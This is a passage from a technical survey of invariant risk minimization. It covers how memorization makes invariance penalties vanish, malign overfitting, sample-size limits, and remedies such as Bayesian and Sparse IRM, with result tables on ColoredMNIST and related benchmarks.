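This guarantee is weak because the bound on the number of examples grows with the square of the preference. With $p_{\max}=10^{12}$, losses of at most 1 and a margin of 1, the bound exceeds $10^{25}$ examples. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best candidate, which is the hard part for a neural network.

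### Pareto optimal does not mean invariant

The ERM solution is itself Pareto optimal, because no model has a lower risk. According to the same survey of mathematical programming, a technically Pareto optimal solution may still be unacceptable on a critical task. For invariance, success depends on whether the objectives distinguish the wanted model from the others.

Chen and colleagues guarantee their method only for *robust* sets of penalties, meaning sets for which no other model has lower penalties than the wanted one. Even a robust set may not be enough, because a model that relies on a shortcut can have equally low penalties. Neither penalty detects the relative-clause classifier from the grammar task, for example. If that classifier also has a lower training risk than the classifier that finds the grammatical number, it dominates the latter under IRMX, and adaptive weights cannot change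 this.

More penalties do not reliably help. Chen and colleagues combined IRMv1 with V-REx, with Fishr and with IB, an information-bottleneck penalty, on the two versions of ColoredMNIST:

| Penalties | Standard, fixed weights | Standard, PAIR | Modified, fixed weights | Modified, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx alone | 68.6 ± 0.7 | | 83.5 ± 2.5 | |
| IRMv1, V-REx | 66.2 ± 1.4 | 68.9 ± 1.1 | 81.8 ± 1.7 | 83.8 ± 1.6 |
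| IRMv1, V-REx, Fishr | 64.8 ± 3.0 | 68.0 ± 1.6 | 79.3 ± 5.8 | 81.4 ± 2.2 |
| IRMv1, V-REx, Fishr, IB | 50.0 ± 0.3 | 66.9 ± 1.8 | 69.6 ± 2.3 | 83.5 ± 3.1 |

With all four penalties and fixed weights, accuracy on the standard task fell to chance, and PAIR raised it by nearly 17 points. This is the best evidence that the solver can handle conflicts that a fixed weighted sum cannot. Yet no combination improved on V-REx alone by more than 0.3 points, and in other pairings PAIR lowered accuracy. With IRMv1 and the calibration penalty CLOvE, fixed weights scored 66.4% and 77.7% on the two tasks, while PAIR scored 65.0% and 75.7%.

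Chen and colleagues recommend using as few penalties as possible, preferably ones with a theoretical reason to work together. They also suspect that noisy penalty estimates from small batches limit the gains on some real datasets, including the cell images.

### Other ways to handle conflicting gradients

*Gradient surgery* changes the gradients instead of looking for weights. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) describes two common versions. PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that opposes another gradient. CAGrad keeps the update within a set distance of the average gradient and, within that limit, chooses the direction that most improves whichever objective improves least.

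In the two-gradient example, PCGrad turns the risk gradient $(1,0)$ into $(0.8,0.4)$ and the penalty gradient $(-0.5,1)$ into $(0,1)$. Their sum, $(0.8,1.4)$, lowers both losses. *CORD* changes only one of the two gradients and lets the user choose which to protect. If the user protects the risk gradient, an invariance penalty can influence training only in directions that do not raise the risk, so it cannot make the model give up a useful shortcut. Protecting the penalty gradient allows the risk to rise but also exposes the model to collapse.

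Much of the recent work on domain generalization deals with conflicts between the environments themselves, which arise even without a penalty. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) tracked ERM on wildlife photographs from several camera locations. When the loss fell at one location, it tended to rise at at least one other. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) treats gradient similarity between environments as an indicator of overfitting to the training environments.

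*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) comes closest to PAIR. It looks for an update that agrees with every environment's gradient and learns a scaling factor for each environment at every round. To reduce batch noise, it compares the model's paths over several updates in each environment instead of single gradients, which could help with PAIR's noisy estimates. But agreement between environments is a different goal from invariance. In ColoredMNIST, colour predicts the label in both training environments, so at first both gradients favour using it and do not conflict.

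Conflicts can also differ between parts of a model. *Balancing Multimodal Domain Generalization via Gradient Modulation and Projection* (2026) studies networks that process video and sound. One loss rewards correct labels, and another rewards features that do not reveal the environment. The two can conflict strongly in the video part of the network but stay aligned in the audio part. Standard remedies that treat all parts alike did worse in the paper's tests. PAIR also applies one set of weights to the whole network, and it usually calculates them from the last layer alone, so they may not reflect a conflict in earlier layers.

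## How large networks satisfy the penalty by memorizing

Once a network has memorized its training data, the risk and the penalty are both zero, so they no longer conflict. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) proved that such a network solves the IRM problem whatever features it uses.

### Why zero loss makes every penalty zero

Suppose that a network has a loss of zero on every training example, including those with randomly flipped labels. Losses can't be negative, so four things follow:

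1. The risk in each training environment is zero, the lowest possible value.
2. No other classifier on the same features could do better in any environment. The network's classifier is therefore optimal in all of them, as the original IRM constraint requires.
3. A smooth function has zero slope at its minimum, so the gradient with respect to the dummy scale is zero, and so is the IRMv1 penalty.
4. All the risks are equal, so the V-REx penalty is zero too.

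The total loss is then zero, the lowest possible value, at any penalty weight $\lambda$, whatever features the network uses. On ColoredMNIST, a network that follows colour and memorizes the exceptions has the same loss as one that follows shape and memorizes the exceptions. Both have a lower loss than the shape-only predictor, whose cross-entropy is 0.56. A larger penalty weight doesn't change this ranking. A stricter test than the dummy scale wouldn't either, because the memorizing network satisfies the original constraint.

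Cross-entropy loss only approaches zero, because $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ is positive for any finite margin $m$, but the conclusion still holds approximately. Lin and colleagues show in their appendix that if every risk is at most $\varepsilon$, the variance of the risks is at most $\varepsilon^2$. If every risk is at most 0.01, the V-REx penalty is therefore at most 0.0001, far below the 0.0075 of a colour-only model.

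Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) proved a similar bound for IRMv1 in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. Let $g$ be the gradient with respect to the dummy scale in one environment, and let $L$ be an upper bound on how fast that gradient can change. A suitable change of scale then lowers the risk by at least $g^2/(2L)$. If the risks sum to at most $\delta$, no single risk can fall by more than $\delta$, so $g^2\le 2L\delta$. For cross-entropy, $L$ grows with the square of the outputs, but the loss shrinks exponentially as the margins grow, so the bound still goes to zero.

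The penalty can be large on the way there. If every training example has the same margin, the values are:

| Margin on every example | Cross-entropy | IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0011 |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0000002 |

At $\lambda=10{,}000$, a memorizing model with a margin of 7 has a total loss of about 0.41, compared with about 0.61 for the shape-only predictor, including the 0.05 that sampling noise adds. A network can reach that margin without passing through the high penalties in the upper rows, because the penalty squares an average over examples. As the network gradually memorizes, overconfident mistakes on some examples can cancel underconfidence on others.

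### Penalties that vanish while the shortcut remains

Krueger and colleagues had already seen both penalties fall towards zero in a long ERM run. Lin and colleagues also measured how much the network still relied on colour. They swapped the colour of each test image and counted how often the predicted class changed. This rate would be 0% for a model that used only shape and 100% for one that used only colour.

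They trained three-layer networks with ERM on 10,000 or 20,000 ColoredMNIST images and calculated the V-REx penalty without adding it to the loss. The penalty started near zero, rose as the network learned to use colour, and then fell to zero as the network memorized the data. At the end of training, 60% to 70% of predictions still changed with the colour. The penalty fell faster in wider networks and with less data. When they repeated the test with the IRMv1 penalty on 5,000 and 10,000 images, it fell in the same way, and 70% to 80% of predictions still depended on colour.

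The penalty reduced the reliance on colour but did not remove it. The penalties of IRMv1, V-REx and InvRat all decayed to zero, while 20% to 40% of predictions still changed with the colour. InvRat penalizes how much a separate classifier for each environment could lower the risk.

Lin and colleagues then varied the amount of training data, using a network with 390 units per hidden layer. The figures are test accuracies in percent:

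| Method | 50,000 images | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 72.45 | 69.45 | 66.99 | 64.15 |
| ERM | 10.80 | 13.58 | 18.20 | 21.04 |
| IRMv1 | 67.45 | 58.67 | 35.60 | 26.19 |
| InvRat | 66.35 | 57.25 | 34.28 | 25.42 |
| V-REx | 69.12 | 63.35 | 43.17 | 32.55 |

IRMv1's advantage over ERM shrinks from 57 points to 5. The oracle loses only 8 points, so 5,000 images are still enough to learn shape. ERM improves slightly with less data, probably because a network that has memorized more noise follows colour less consistently.

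Width has a similar effect. With 10,000 images, V-REx's test accuracy fell from 55.2% to 32.4% as the hidden layers grew from 64 to 1,024 units. Training accuracy also suggests memorization. Without weight decay, IRMv1 reached 95.2% on 10,000 training images, although no rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85%. Its test accuracy was 21.8%.

The training schedule probably made these results worse. Lin and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps, several times as many as in the original ColoredMNIST experiment, and reported accuracy at the last step. They used a penalty weight of 10,000 and found that raising the weight above 1,000 made little difference, which is consistent with the zero-loss argument.

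### Not every failure with little data is memorization

Lin and colleagues also ran a regression with two invariant and two spurious inputs. As the training set shrank from 5,000 examples to 500, IRMv1's test mean squared error rose from 2.15 to 13.75, while the oracle's stayed near 1. They count this as overfitting too, but sampling noise in the penalty is a more likely cause, because a linear model with four inputs cannot memorize 500 noisy examples.

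Similar environments also weaken the penalty's signal. As Yoshida and Slavakis made the two environments in a regression more alike, IRMv1's average squared error in the coefficients of the spurious inputs rose from 0.21 to 0.46 and then 0.69. The first figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.35 over three runs. Memorization can't explain the trend, because the model had only ten coefficients and each environment had 1,000 examples.

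A large network does not always do worse. On ColoredMNIST with 50,000 training images, Yoshida and Slavakis got 65.7% accuracy from IRMv1 with a network of about 0.3 million parameters and 64.7% with a ResNet-18 of 11.7 million. They chose settings using validation data from the test environment, which can hide overfitting that would show up in last-step figures like those of Lin and colleagues. They also had five times as many images as the run in which V-REx collapsed as the network got wider. Network size probably matters mainly relative to the amount of data.

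A lower training penalty did not mean a better model. When the ResNet-18 was trained with IRMv1, the penalty on the training data approached zero during the last 50 epochs. Training with two modified versions of the penalty left the IRMv1 penalty higher but gave better test accuracy.

### Malign overfitting

Memorization is often harmless when the test data resembles the training data, which is called *benign overfitting*. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that memorization can make invariance impossible to learn. Their result covers every learning method that fits the training data with a margin, not just those that use particular penalties.

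In their model, the label $y$ is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, and an input in environment $e$ is

$$x=y\,(\mu_c+\theta_e\,\mu_s)+\text{noise}.$$

The vector $\mu_c$ is the invariant or "core" signal and $\mu_s$ is the spurious one. They are perpendicular, with lengths $r_c$ and $r_s$, and point in random directions in $d$-dimensional space. The noise is normally distributed, with the same variance in every direction. Only $\theta_e$, the strength and sign of the spurious signal, changes between environments. There are $N_1$ training examples with $\theta_1=1$ and $N_2$ with another value $\theta_2$, and $d$ is much larger than the total number of examples, $N$.

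The *robust error* of a linear classifier $w$ is its highest error rate over all $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$. If $w\cdot\mu_s$ is at least as large as $w\cdot\mu_c$, some $\theta$ in that range makes the spurious signal cancel the core signal exactly. At that $\theta$ the classifier is wrong half the time, so its robust error is at least one half.

The theorem concerns classifiers that separate the training data with a normalized margin $\gamma$. This means that every example lies on the correct side of the boundary, at a distance of more than $\gamma$ times the typical length of the noise. For any $\gamma$ up to $1/(4\sqrt N)$ and more than 65 examples per environment, and provided that $\theta_2$ is not too negative, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension for which three statements hold, each with a probability of at least 99%:

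- A two-stage algorithm learns a classifier whose robust error is as small as desired.
- A simple average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, separates the data with a margin above $1/(4\sqrt N)$.
- Any classifier learned from the data that separates it with margin $\gamma$ has a robust error of at least one half.

The third statement is the surprising one. When $\theta_2=0$, so that the second environment contains no spurious signal, the reasoning is roughly as follows:

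1. A learning method knows $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ only through the training examples. Any part of $w$ perpendicular to all of them is a blind guess, and in a high-dimensional space a blind guess is almost perpendicular to both signals. So $w$ is in effect a weighted sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label.
2. The noise in different examples is almost perpendicular too, so one example does little to help classify another. To reach margin $\gamma$, each example needs a weight of about $\gamma$ or more (with $w$ and the noise vectors scaled to length 1).
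3. The weights in the first environment therefore add up to at least about $N_1\gamma$, and each of these examples adds some spurious signal to $w$.
4. Examples from the second environment add only core signal, but because $w$ has length 1, their weights can add up to at most about $\sqrt{N_2}$.

Combining these limits gives

$$\frac{w\cdot\mu_s}{w\cdot\mu_c}\ \gtrsim\ \frac{r_s^2}{r_c^2}\cdot\frac{N_1\gamma}{N_1\gamma+\sqrt{N_2}}.$$

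With 800 and 100 examples and $\gamma=1/120$, the last fraction is 0.4. Ignoring constants, the classifier fails if $r_s^2$ is more than 2.5 times $r_c^2$. A larger margin or a smaller second environment makes failure more likely.

The invariant classifier given by the vector $\mu_c$ ignores the spurious signal and, when the target error is small enough, classifies all $N$ training examples correctly with high probability. But many other vectors separate the same examples with a similar or larger margin. A better optimizer would not help, because nothing in the data distinguishes $\mu_c$ from these other vectors.

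The theorem's signal strengths are chosen after the margin is fixed, so it gives a hard problem for each margin but not a single problem that is hard for every margin. It also covers only linear classifiers. Wald and colleagues expect it to extend to nonlinear ones but have not proved this.

### Fitting the invariant part separately

The algorithm in the first statement avoids the problem by applying the invariance constraint to just two numbers:

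1. Split the data from each environment into two parts.
2. On the first part, compute a classifier $w_e$ for each environment by averaging the inputs multiplied by their labels.
3. On the second part, find the combination $v_1w_1+v_2w_2$ with the highest average score for the correct label, subject to a constraint: the average output on positive examples must be the same in both environments. The larger of $|v_1|$ and $|v_2|$ is fixed at 1.

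With unlimited data, the constraint becomes $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2=0$, which removes the spurious signal. For example, if $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0.5$, the solution is $v_1=-0.5$ and $v_2=1$. The spurious parts cancel and half of the core signal remains. The final classifier no longer has to reach margin $\gamma$ on every training example. The guarantee holds only with enough data from each environment and a clear difference between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.

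IRMv1 tends to do the opposite. Wald and colleagues proved that for linear models on separable data, with a loss such as the logistic loss, the IRMv1 solution approaches the classifier with the largest possible margin as weight decay goes to zero. Larger margins lower both the loss and the penalty, as in the table of margins above. IRMv1 therefore favours the kind of solution that, according to the theorem, will fail.

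Wald and colleagues trained linear models with ERM, IRMv1, V-REx and three other methods in simulations with $\theta_1=1$, $\theta_2=0$ and 800 and 100 examples. In low dimensions, the methods designed for invariance clearly beat ERM on robust accuracy. Above about 100 dimensions, they began to fit the training data perfectly and lost this advantage, and IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM. The two-stage algorithm, with a V-REx penalty in its second stage, did not fit the training data perfectly and learned robust classifiers as the dimension grew.

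The second experiment trained a classifier to recognize waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset, using a fairness penalty instead of IRM. The penalty was meant to equalize the share of waterbirds the classifier missed on land and water backgrounds. Wald and colleagues computed between 50 and 2,500 random features from those of a fixed ResNet-18 and trained a logistic regression on them with 4,795 images. The penalty narrowed the gap between backgrounds in models with fewer than about 1,000 features. Models with more features could fit all the training data, and the penalty had almost no effect. In the two-stage version, the penalty reduced the gap by 20% on average, whatever the number of features.

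For Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues used the whole training set in both stages, because splitting it would have left too few examples to measure the gap. The improvement there must therefore come from restricting the penalized stage to two weights rather than from fresh data.

### How much data invariance needs

Recent theoretical work has found limits on what small samples allow, even without memorization. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) studied linear regression with several candidate sets of features, at least one of them invariant, and a few labelled examples from the target environment. They asked how many of these examples are needed to benefit from the best candidate.

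They found that the number of labelled examples needed grows in proportion to $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in target risk between the best candidate and the others. With fewer examples, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better candidate, even with unlimited source data. If two candidates differ by 0.01, on the order of 100 labelled examples are needed, ignoring constants. Comparing their validation errors may take on the order of 10,000, because that approach can need $1/\Delta^2$. Large shifts between environments create large differences in risk, so knowing what is invariant is most useful when the environments differ strongly.

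Adding environments does not fully compensate for having few examples in each. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) shows that roughly $a/E+b$ examples per environment are enough to guarantee a given error for ERM, where $E$ is the number of environments. The term $b$ does not shrink as $E$ grows. However, the result does not prove that smaller samples must fail.

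Zheng's theorem also does not apply to networks that can memorize their training data. It requires each environment to have more examples than the model's VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples the model can fit under every possible labelling. A network that can fit any labels on one environment's data has a VC dimension at least as large as the number of examples in that environment.

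A companion paper, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), considers a penalty on the size of the model instead of its invariance. For kernel methods, the variable part of the paper's stability bound is inversely proportional to the product of the penalty weight and the total number of examples, so if the data is halved, the weight has to double to keep that part the same.

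*Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) bounds test risk with separate terms for invariance, model complexity and estimation error. One of the invariance terms reflects how well a finite sample can show whether invariance holds, so measuring invariance is a separate source of error in the bound.

### Checking the penalty on held-out data

Wald and colleagues recommend imposing invariance on data that the model has not fitted. The same idea gives a simple check that needs no data from the test environment:

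1. Before training, set aside some examples from each training environment and keep the environments separate.
2. After training, calculate the risk and the penalty in each environment on both the training and the held-out examples.
3. Multiply all the model's outputs by a single number, the same for every environment, chosen to minimize the held-out loss. Then calculate the held-out penalty again.

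A held-out penalty far above the training penalty is a sign of memorization. The third step is needed because a model that has memorized its data is usually overconfident on new examples, and IRMv1 penalizes overconfidence whichever feature causes it. The table shows idealized values for ColoredMNIST. The memorizing models have a margin of 10 on every training image and are equally confident on new images, where they follow a single feature:

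| Model | Training penalty | Held-out penalty | Held-out penalty after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized, follows colour on new images | 0.0000002 | 2.5 | 0.0075 |
| Memorized, follows shape on new images | 0.0000002 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Colour only, nothing memorized | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| Shape only, nothing memorized | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before rescaling, the memorizing model that follows shape has the highest held-out penalty, although it relies on the right feature. After rescaling, only the two models that follow colour still have a penalty. The V-REx penalty distinguishes the two memorizing models even without rescaling, because the one that follows colour has held-out risks of about 2.0 and 1.0 in the two environments, while the one that follows shape has a risk of about 2.5 in both.

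The held-out sets have to be large enough to measure such small values. With 1,000 images per environment, sampling noise gives a shape-only model an IRMv1 penalty of about 0.0002, well below the 0.0075 of a colour-only model. With 100 images, the shape-only model's penalty rises to about 0.002, and a single measurement could easily be misleading. Small environments therefore involve a trade-off, because holding out more images makes the measurement more reliable but leaves less data for training, which makes memorization easier.

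The check can't detect a shortcut whose penalty is zero even with unlimited data, such as the relative clauses in the grammar task.

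## Bayesian and other remedies for an overfitted penalty

A network that has memorized its training data has a penalty near zero whichever feature it uses. Lin and colleagues proved this in a 2022 paper, where they also proposed Bayesian invariant risk minimization (BIRM) as a remedy. BIRM calculates the penalty over many random classifiers instead of one, so a network can no longer remove it simply by fitting every training label.

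### One posterior for all environments and one for each

BIRM splits the network into a feature extractor with weights $u$ and a final linear classifier with weights $w$. Instead of looking for the single best $w$, as ordinary training does, Bayesian inference produces a *posterior*, a probability distribution over $w$ that combines a prior, chosen in advance, with the evidence in the data. The posterior is wide when there is little data and narrows as more arrives.

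For a given set of features, BIRM estimates a shared posterior $q$ from the pooled data and a separate posterior $q^e$ from each environment. If the features are invariant, these posteriors should be nearly the same. On ColoredMNIST with 25,000 images per environment, the posterior for a classifier that sees only shape would be centred near 1.10 in both environments. For a classifier that sees only colour, the posteriors would be centred near 1.39 and 2.20, with standard deviations of only about 0.02.

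Cross-entropy is the negative log-likelihood of the labels, so the objective can be written in terms of the expected risk $\bar R^e(q)$, the average loss in environment $e$ over classifiers drawn from $q$:

$$\min_u\ \sum_e\Big[\bar R^e(q)+\lambda\big(\bar R^e(q)-\bar R^e(q^e)\big)\Big].$$

For each environment, the penalty is how much higher the expected log-likelihood is with that environment's own classifiers than with the shared ones. If each posterior shrinks to a single value, this becomes the InvRat penalty.

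Lin and colleagues proved that the gap for invariant features tends to zero as the number of examples grows. They did not prove that a small gap implies invariance. The relative-clause classifier from the grammar task is a counterexample, because its posteriors would be the same in the two training environments.

### Why random classifiers make memorizing costly

Lin and colleagues argue that a single fitted classifier is unstable when data is scarce and that a posterior is less prone to overfitting. Their simplified version of BIRM makes it possible to calculate the effect. In that version the classifier is one number, the dummy scale of IRMv1, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ that the user sets. If each environment's classifiers come from a small gradient step of size $\eta$, the gap is approximately

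$$\eta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\frac{\partial R^e}{\partial w}\Big]\Big)^2.$$

IRMv1 measures this slope only at $w=1$, where a memorizing network is almost flat. BIRM averages it over a range of scales. Some of the draws are close to zero or negative, and there a memorizing network's loss is steep. The table compares the two for idealized ColoredMNIST models with $\sigma=0.5$:

| Model | Squared slope at $w=1$ | Squared average slope, $\sigma=0.5$ |
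|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0 | 0 |
| Colour only | 0.0075 | 0.011 |
| Memorized, margin of 3 on every image | 0.020 | 0.084 |
| Memorized, margin of 7 | 0.00004 | 0.070 |
| Memorized, margin of 10 | 0.0000002 | 0.091 |

The shape and colour models can adjust the size of their outputs to the random scales. The shape model then has a slope of zero in both environments, while the colour model still has opposite slopes in the two. A larger scale always lowers the loss of a network that classifies every image correctly, so the network's average slope does not fade as its margins grow. Averaging over the scales therefore discourages memorization, whichever feature the network would use on new images. With memorization ruled out, the penalty can distinguish shape from colour again.

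The protection depends on the standard deviation $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.1$, negative scales almost never occur, and the squared average slope at a margin of 10 is only 0.0000006. The calculation also assumes equal margins, but in a real network the slopes of a few badly misclassified examples could cancel the rest.

### How the algorithm works

The full algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch from each environment and compute its features.
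2. Update the shared posterior. BIRM uses *variational inference*, which searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the true posterior. Here the family consists of normal distributions in which the classifier's weights vary independently. The search maximizes the expected log-likelihood minus a term that grows as the distribution moves away from the prior, a normal distribution centred on zero.
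3. For each environment, move the mean of the shared posterior by one gradient step that lowers the loss there, and keep the variance. This replaces a complete fit for each environment.
4. Draw random classifiers from the posteriors, estimate the objective and update the feature extractor.

The single gradient step in step 3 is a reasonable approximation when the posteriors are already close, as they should be once the features are nearly invariant.

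The penalty in step 4 is a small difference between two noisy averages, so BIRM uses the same random numbers for both. Suppose the loss in one environment is $\tfrac12(w-1.1)^2$, the shared posterior has mean 1.0, the environment's own posterior has mean 1.1, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The true difference is then 0.005. One draw uses $w=1+0.5\epsilon$ for the shared classifier and $w^e=1.1+0.5\epsilon'$ for the environment's, where $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ are standard normal.

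With independent noise, say $\epsilon=0.8$ and $\epsilon'=-1.2$, the two losses are 0.045 and 0.18, so the estimated gap is −0.135. If both classifiers use $\epsilon=0.8$, the losses are 0.045 and 0.08, and the estimate is −0.035. In general, shared noise gives

$$\tfrac12(0.5\epsilon-0.1)^2-\tfrac12(0.5\epsilon)^2=0.005-0.05\,\epsilon,$$

because the $\epsilon^2$ terms cancel. The standard deviation is 0.05, compared with 0.255 for independent noise, which would need 26 draws to reach the same precision. If the two means coincide, shared noise gives exactly zero on every draw, while independent noise still has a standard deviation of 0.25. At a penalty weight of 10,000, that would change the loss by thousands.

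In an ablation on 20,000 ColoredMNIST images, the full method reached a test accuracy of 67.0%. Accuracy fell to 63.9% without shared noise, and to 57.3%, almost exactly InvRat's score, with single classifiers instead of distributions. Replacing the single gradient step with a full fit for each environment gave 67.3%, only 0.3 points higher than the full method.

Posteriors are also useful when environments arrive one after another and the old data is no longer available. With fixed features, the posterior after the first environment can serve as the prior for the second. But if the algorithm keeps only this running posterior, it ends up with the same distribution it would get from pooled data, which still relies on the shortcut. A variational form of IRM for sequential environments therefore also needs a record of which parameters fit each earlier environment, and that record becomes outdated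 when the feature extractor changes.

### The gain is largest when data is scarce

On ColoredMNIST, Lin and colleagues compared BIRM with the other penalties at seven training-set sizes. V-REx was the best of those penalties at every size. The figures are test accuracies in percent:

| Training images | V-REx | BIRM | Difference | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 69.12 | 69.97 | 0.9 | 72.45 |
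| 30,000 | 66.94 | 69.06 | 2.1 | 70.19 |
| 20,000 | 63.35 | 67.02 | 3.7 | 69.45 |
| 15,000 | 56.50 | 66.78 | 10.3 | 68.11 |
| 10,000 | 43.17 | 66.40 | 23.2 | 66.99 |
| 5,000 | 32.55 | 60.01 | 27.5 | 64.15 |

With the standard 50,000 images, BIRM improves accuracy by less than a percentage point. With 5,000, it nearly doubles V-REx's accuracy and comes within about four points of the oracle. The strongest alternative at that size is DILU, with 43.8%. DILU also learns a distribution over classifiers but has no IRM penalty.

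BIRM was also less sensitive to the size of the network. With 10,000 images, its accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 63.5% as the hidden layers grew from 64 to 1,024 units, while the same increase lowered V-REx's accuracy by 23 points. As BIRM's penalty fell, the share of its predictions that changed with the colour fell towards zero.

In the regression with two invariant and two spurious inputs, BIRM's mean squared error with 500 examples was 3.86, compared with 13.75 for IRMv1. The regression model is too small to memorize its data, so averaging over classifiers probably also makes the penalty less sensitive to sampling noise.

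Two harder tasks used a ResNet-18. ColoredObject places eight kinds of object on coloured backgrounds, and CifarMnist joins a small photograph, which determines the label, to a digit that acts as the shortcut. In both, the shortcut matches the label 99.9% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other and 10% at test:

| Method | CifarMnist (%) | ColoredObject (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 39.5 ± 0.4 | 49.8 ± 0.4 |
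| IRMv1 | 51.3 ± 3.0 | 71.4 ± 0.2 |
| V-REx | 50.1 ± 2.2 | 73.2 ± 2.9 |
| InvRat | 52.3 ± 0.9 | 73.5 ± 1.5 |
| BIRM | 59.3 ± 2.3 | 78.1 ± 0.6 |
| Oracle | 83.7 ± 1.5 | 85.3 ± 0.6 |

BIRM beats the next best method by 4.6 points on ColoredObject and by 7.0 points on CifarMnist. It still scores 24 points below the oracle on CifarMnist, so removing overfitting from the penalty evidently solves only part of the problem there.

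The extra computation is modest because only the last layer has a posterior. Training took 1.5 times as long as it did with IRMv1 for the small ColoredMNIST network and 1.1 times as long for the ResNet-18. The finished model predicts without sampling, so prediction takes no extra computation.

### Weight decay, early stopping and smaller networks

Standard remedies for overfitting are simpler than a posterior. Weight decay limits the network's margins, and early stopping ends training before the network has memorized much. Lin and colleagues tried both with IRMv1 on 10,000 ColoredMNIST images:

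| Method | Weight decay | Early stopping | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 0.001 | no | 86.4 | 35.6 |
| IRMv1 | 0.01 | no | 65.3 | 49.8 |
| IRMv1 | 0.1 | no | 50.5 | 50.4 |
| IRMv1 | 0.001 | yes | 84.2 | 41.9 |
| IRMv1 | 0.01 | yes | 63.6 | 50.7 |
| BIRM | 0.001 | no | 66.7 | 66.4 |

The best of these IRMv1 runs reached 50.7%, which is no better than guessing. With a weight decay of 0.1, training and test accuracy are both at chance, as in a collapsed model, so regularization has replaced one failure with another. At 0.01, training accuracy is still about 13 to 16 points above test accuracy, which suggests that the network uses colour. BIRM's training and test accuracies are almost equal, as expected of a model that relies on shape.

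The comparison is narrow because it varies weight decay in steps of a factor of ten and keeps the penalty weight fixed at 10,000. Since weight decay changes which penalty weights are useful, tuning the two together might do better. Still, the results show that the usual settings are not enough.

Another remedy is to use a smaller network. *RELand* (2023), a system that estimates landmine risk, simplifies TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, before applying IRM. The simplified network learns one mask over the input features instead of a new mask at every decision step, and omits the layers that the steps share. This suits a problem with few, carefully chosen inputs. Shrinking the network is not enough on ColoredMNIST, where V-REx with 64 units per layer and 10,000 images still scored 12 points below BIRM.

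### Limiting the number of weights

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, keep a large network but use only some of its weights. Each weight in the feature extractor has a probability of being switched on, and the sum of these probabilities cannot exceed a limit $K$. At every step, the algorithm draws a random on-off mask, calculates the IRM loss of the masked network and updates both the weights and the probabilities. The idea is that when $K$ is small, the network cannot use all the spurious and random features, so it must rely on the invariant ones to achieve a low loss.

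The timing of the pruning matters. An earlier method trained the full network first and pruned it afterwards. If training has already settled on spurious features, pruning cannot bring back the invariant ones. The table gives test accuracies in percent for IRMv1 with 20,000 ColoredMNIST images:

| Units per hidden layer | IRMv1 | Pruned after training | Sparse IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
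| 64 | 55.6 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 66.9 |
| 160 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 67.3 |
| 390 | 47.3 | 65.5 | 67.9 | 70.0 |
| 640 | 36.8 | 53.6 | 68.5 | 71.6 |

Sparse IRM keeps improving as the network grows, while the other two penalized methods get worse at the largest sizes. Sparsity is not enough without a penalty, since sparse ERM scored 23.4% with 50,000 images and 390 units, only one percentage point above ordinary ERM.

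Zhou and colleagues also tested whether colour was still present in the features. They trained a second network to predict colour from the features, using images in which colour was random. It predicted colour correctly on 89.2% of test images with IRMv1 features and 50.0% with Sparse IRM features, which is chance. The chance-level result is stronger evidence of invariance than test accuracy, because it shows that the Sparse IRM features no longer contain a usable colour signal.

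Limited capacity is probably not the whole explanation. Their algorithm keeps half of the weights, which in a 390-unit network leaves about 150,000, still three times the number of images in the full dataset. The random masks may help in the same way as BIRM's random classifiers, since both average the loss over many models.

On a ResNet-18, Sparse IRM with the IRMv1 penalty scored 87.4% on ColoredObject and 63.9% on CifarMnist, compared with 78.1% and 59.3% for BIRM. The ColoredObject comparison may be unfair, because BIRM's score is identical to the one in its original paper, where 10% of the labels were random, while Zhou and colleagues used 5%. Scores from the two papers are hard to compare in any case. For IRMv1 with 390 units and 20,000 ColoredMNIST images, Lin and colleagues report 58.7% and Zhou and colleagues report 47.3%.

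The theory behind Sparse IRM covers a linear model whose inputs include invariant, spurious and random features. The theorem states that when the budget equals the number of invariant features, those features have the lowest loss of any set within the budget, if the number of examples exceeds a constant plus a multiple of the logarithm of the total number of features. Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, found errors in the proof, where quantities measured on the sample were confused with their true values. Their corrected result keeps the logarithm but adds a factor that grows polynomially with the number of invariant features. It also assumes a search through every possible set of features.

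They point out, too, that Sparse IRM removes weights inside the network, whereas the theorem is about selecting features. Their own method applies the limit to the last layer. After each gradient step it keeps a fixed number of the largest classifier weights and sets the others to zero. They compared the methods on a ResNet-18 trained on photographs joined to digits, and on a small network trained on a ten-class version of ColoredMNIST:

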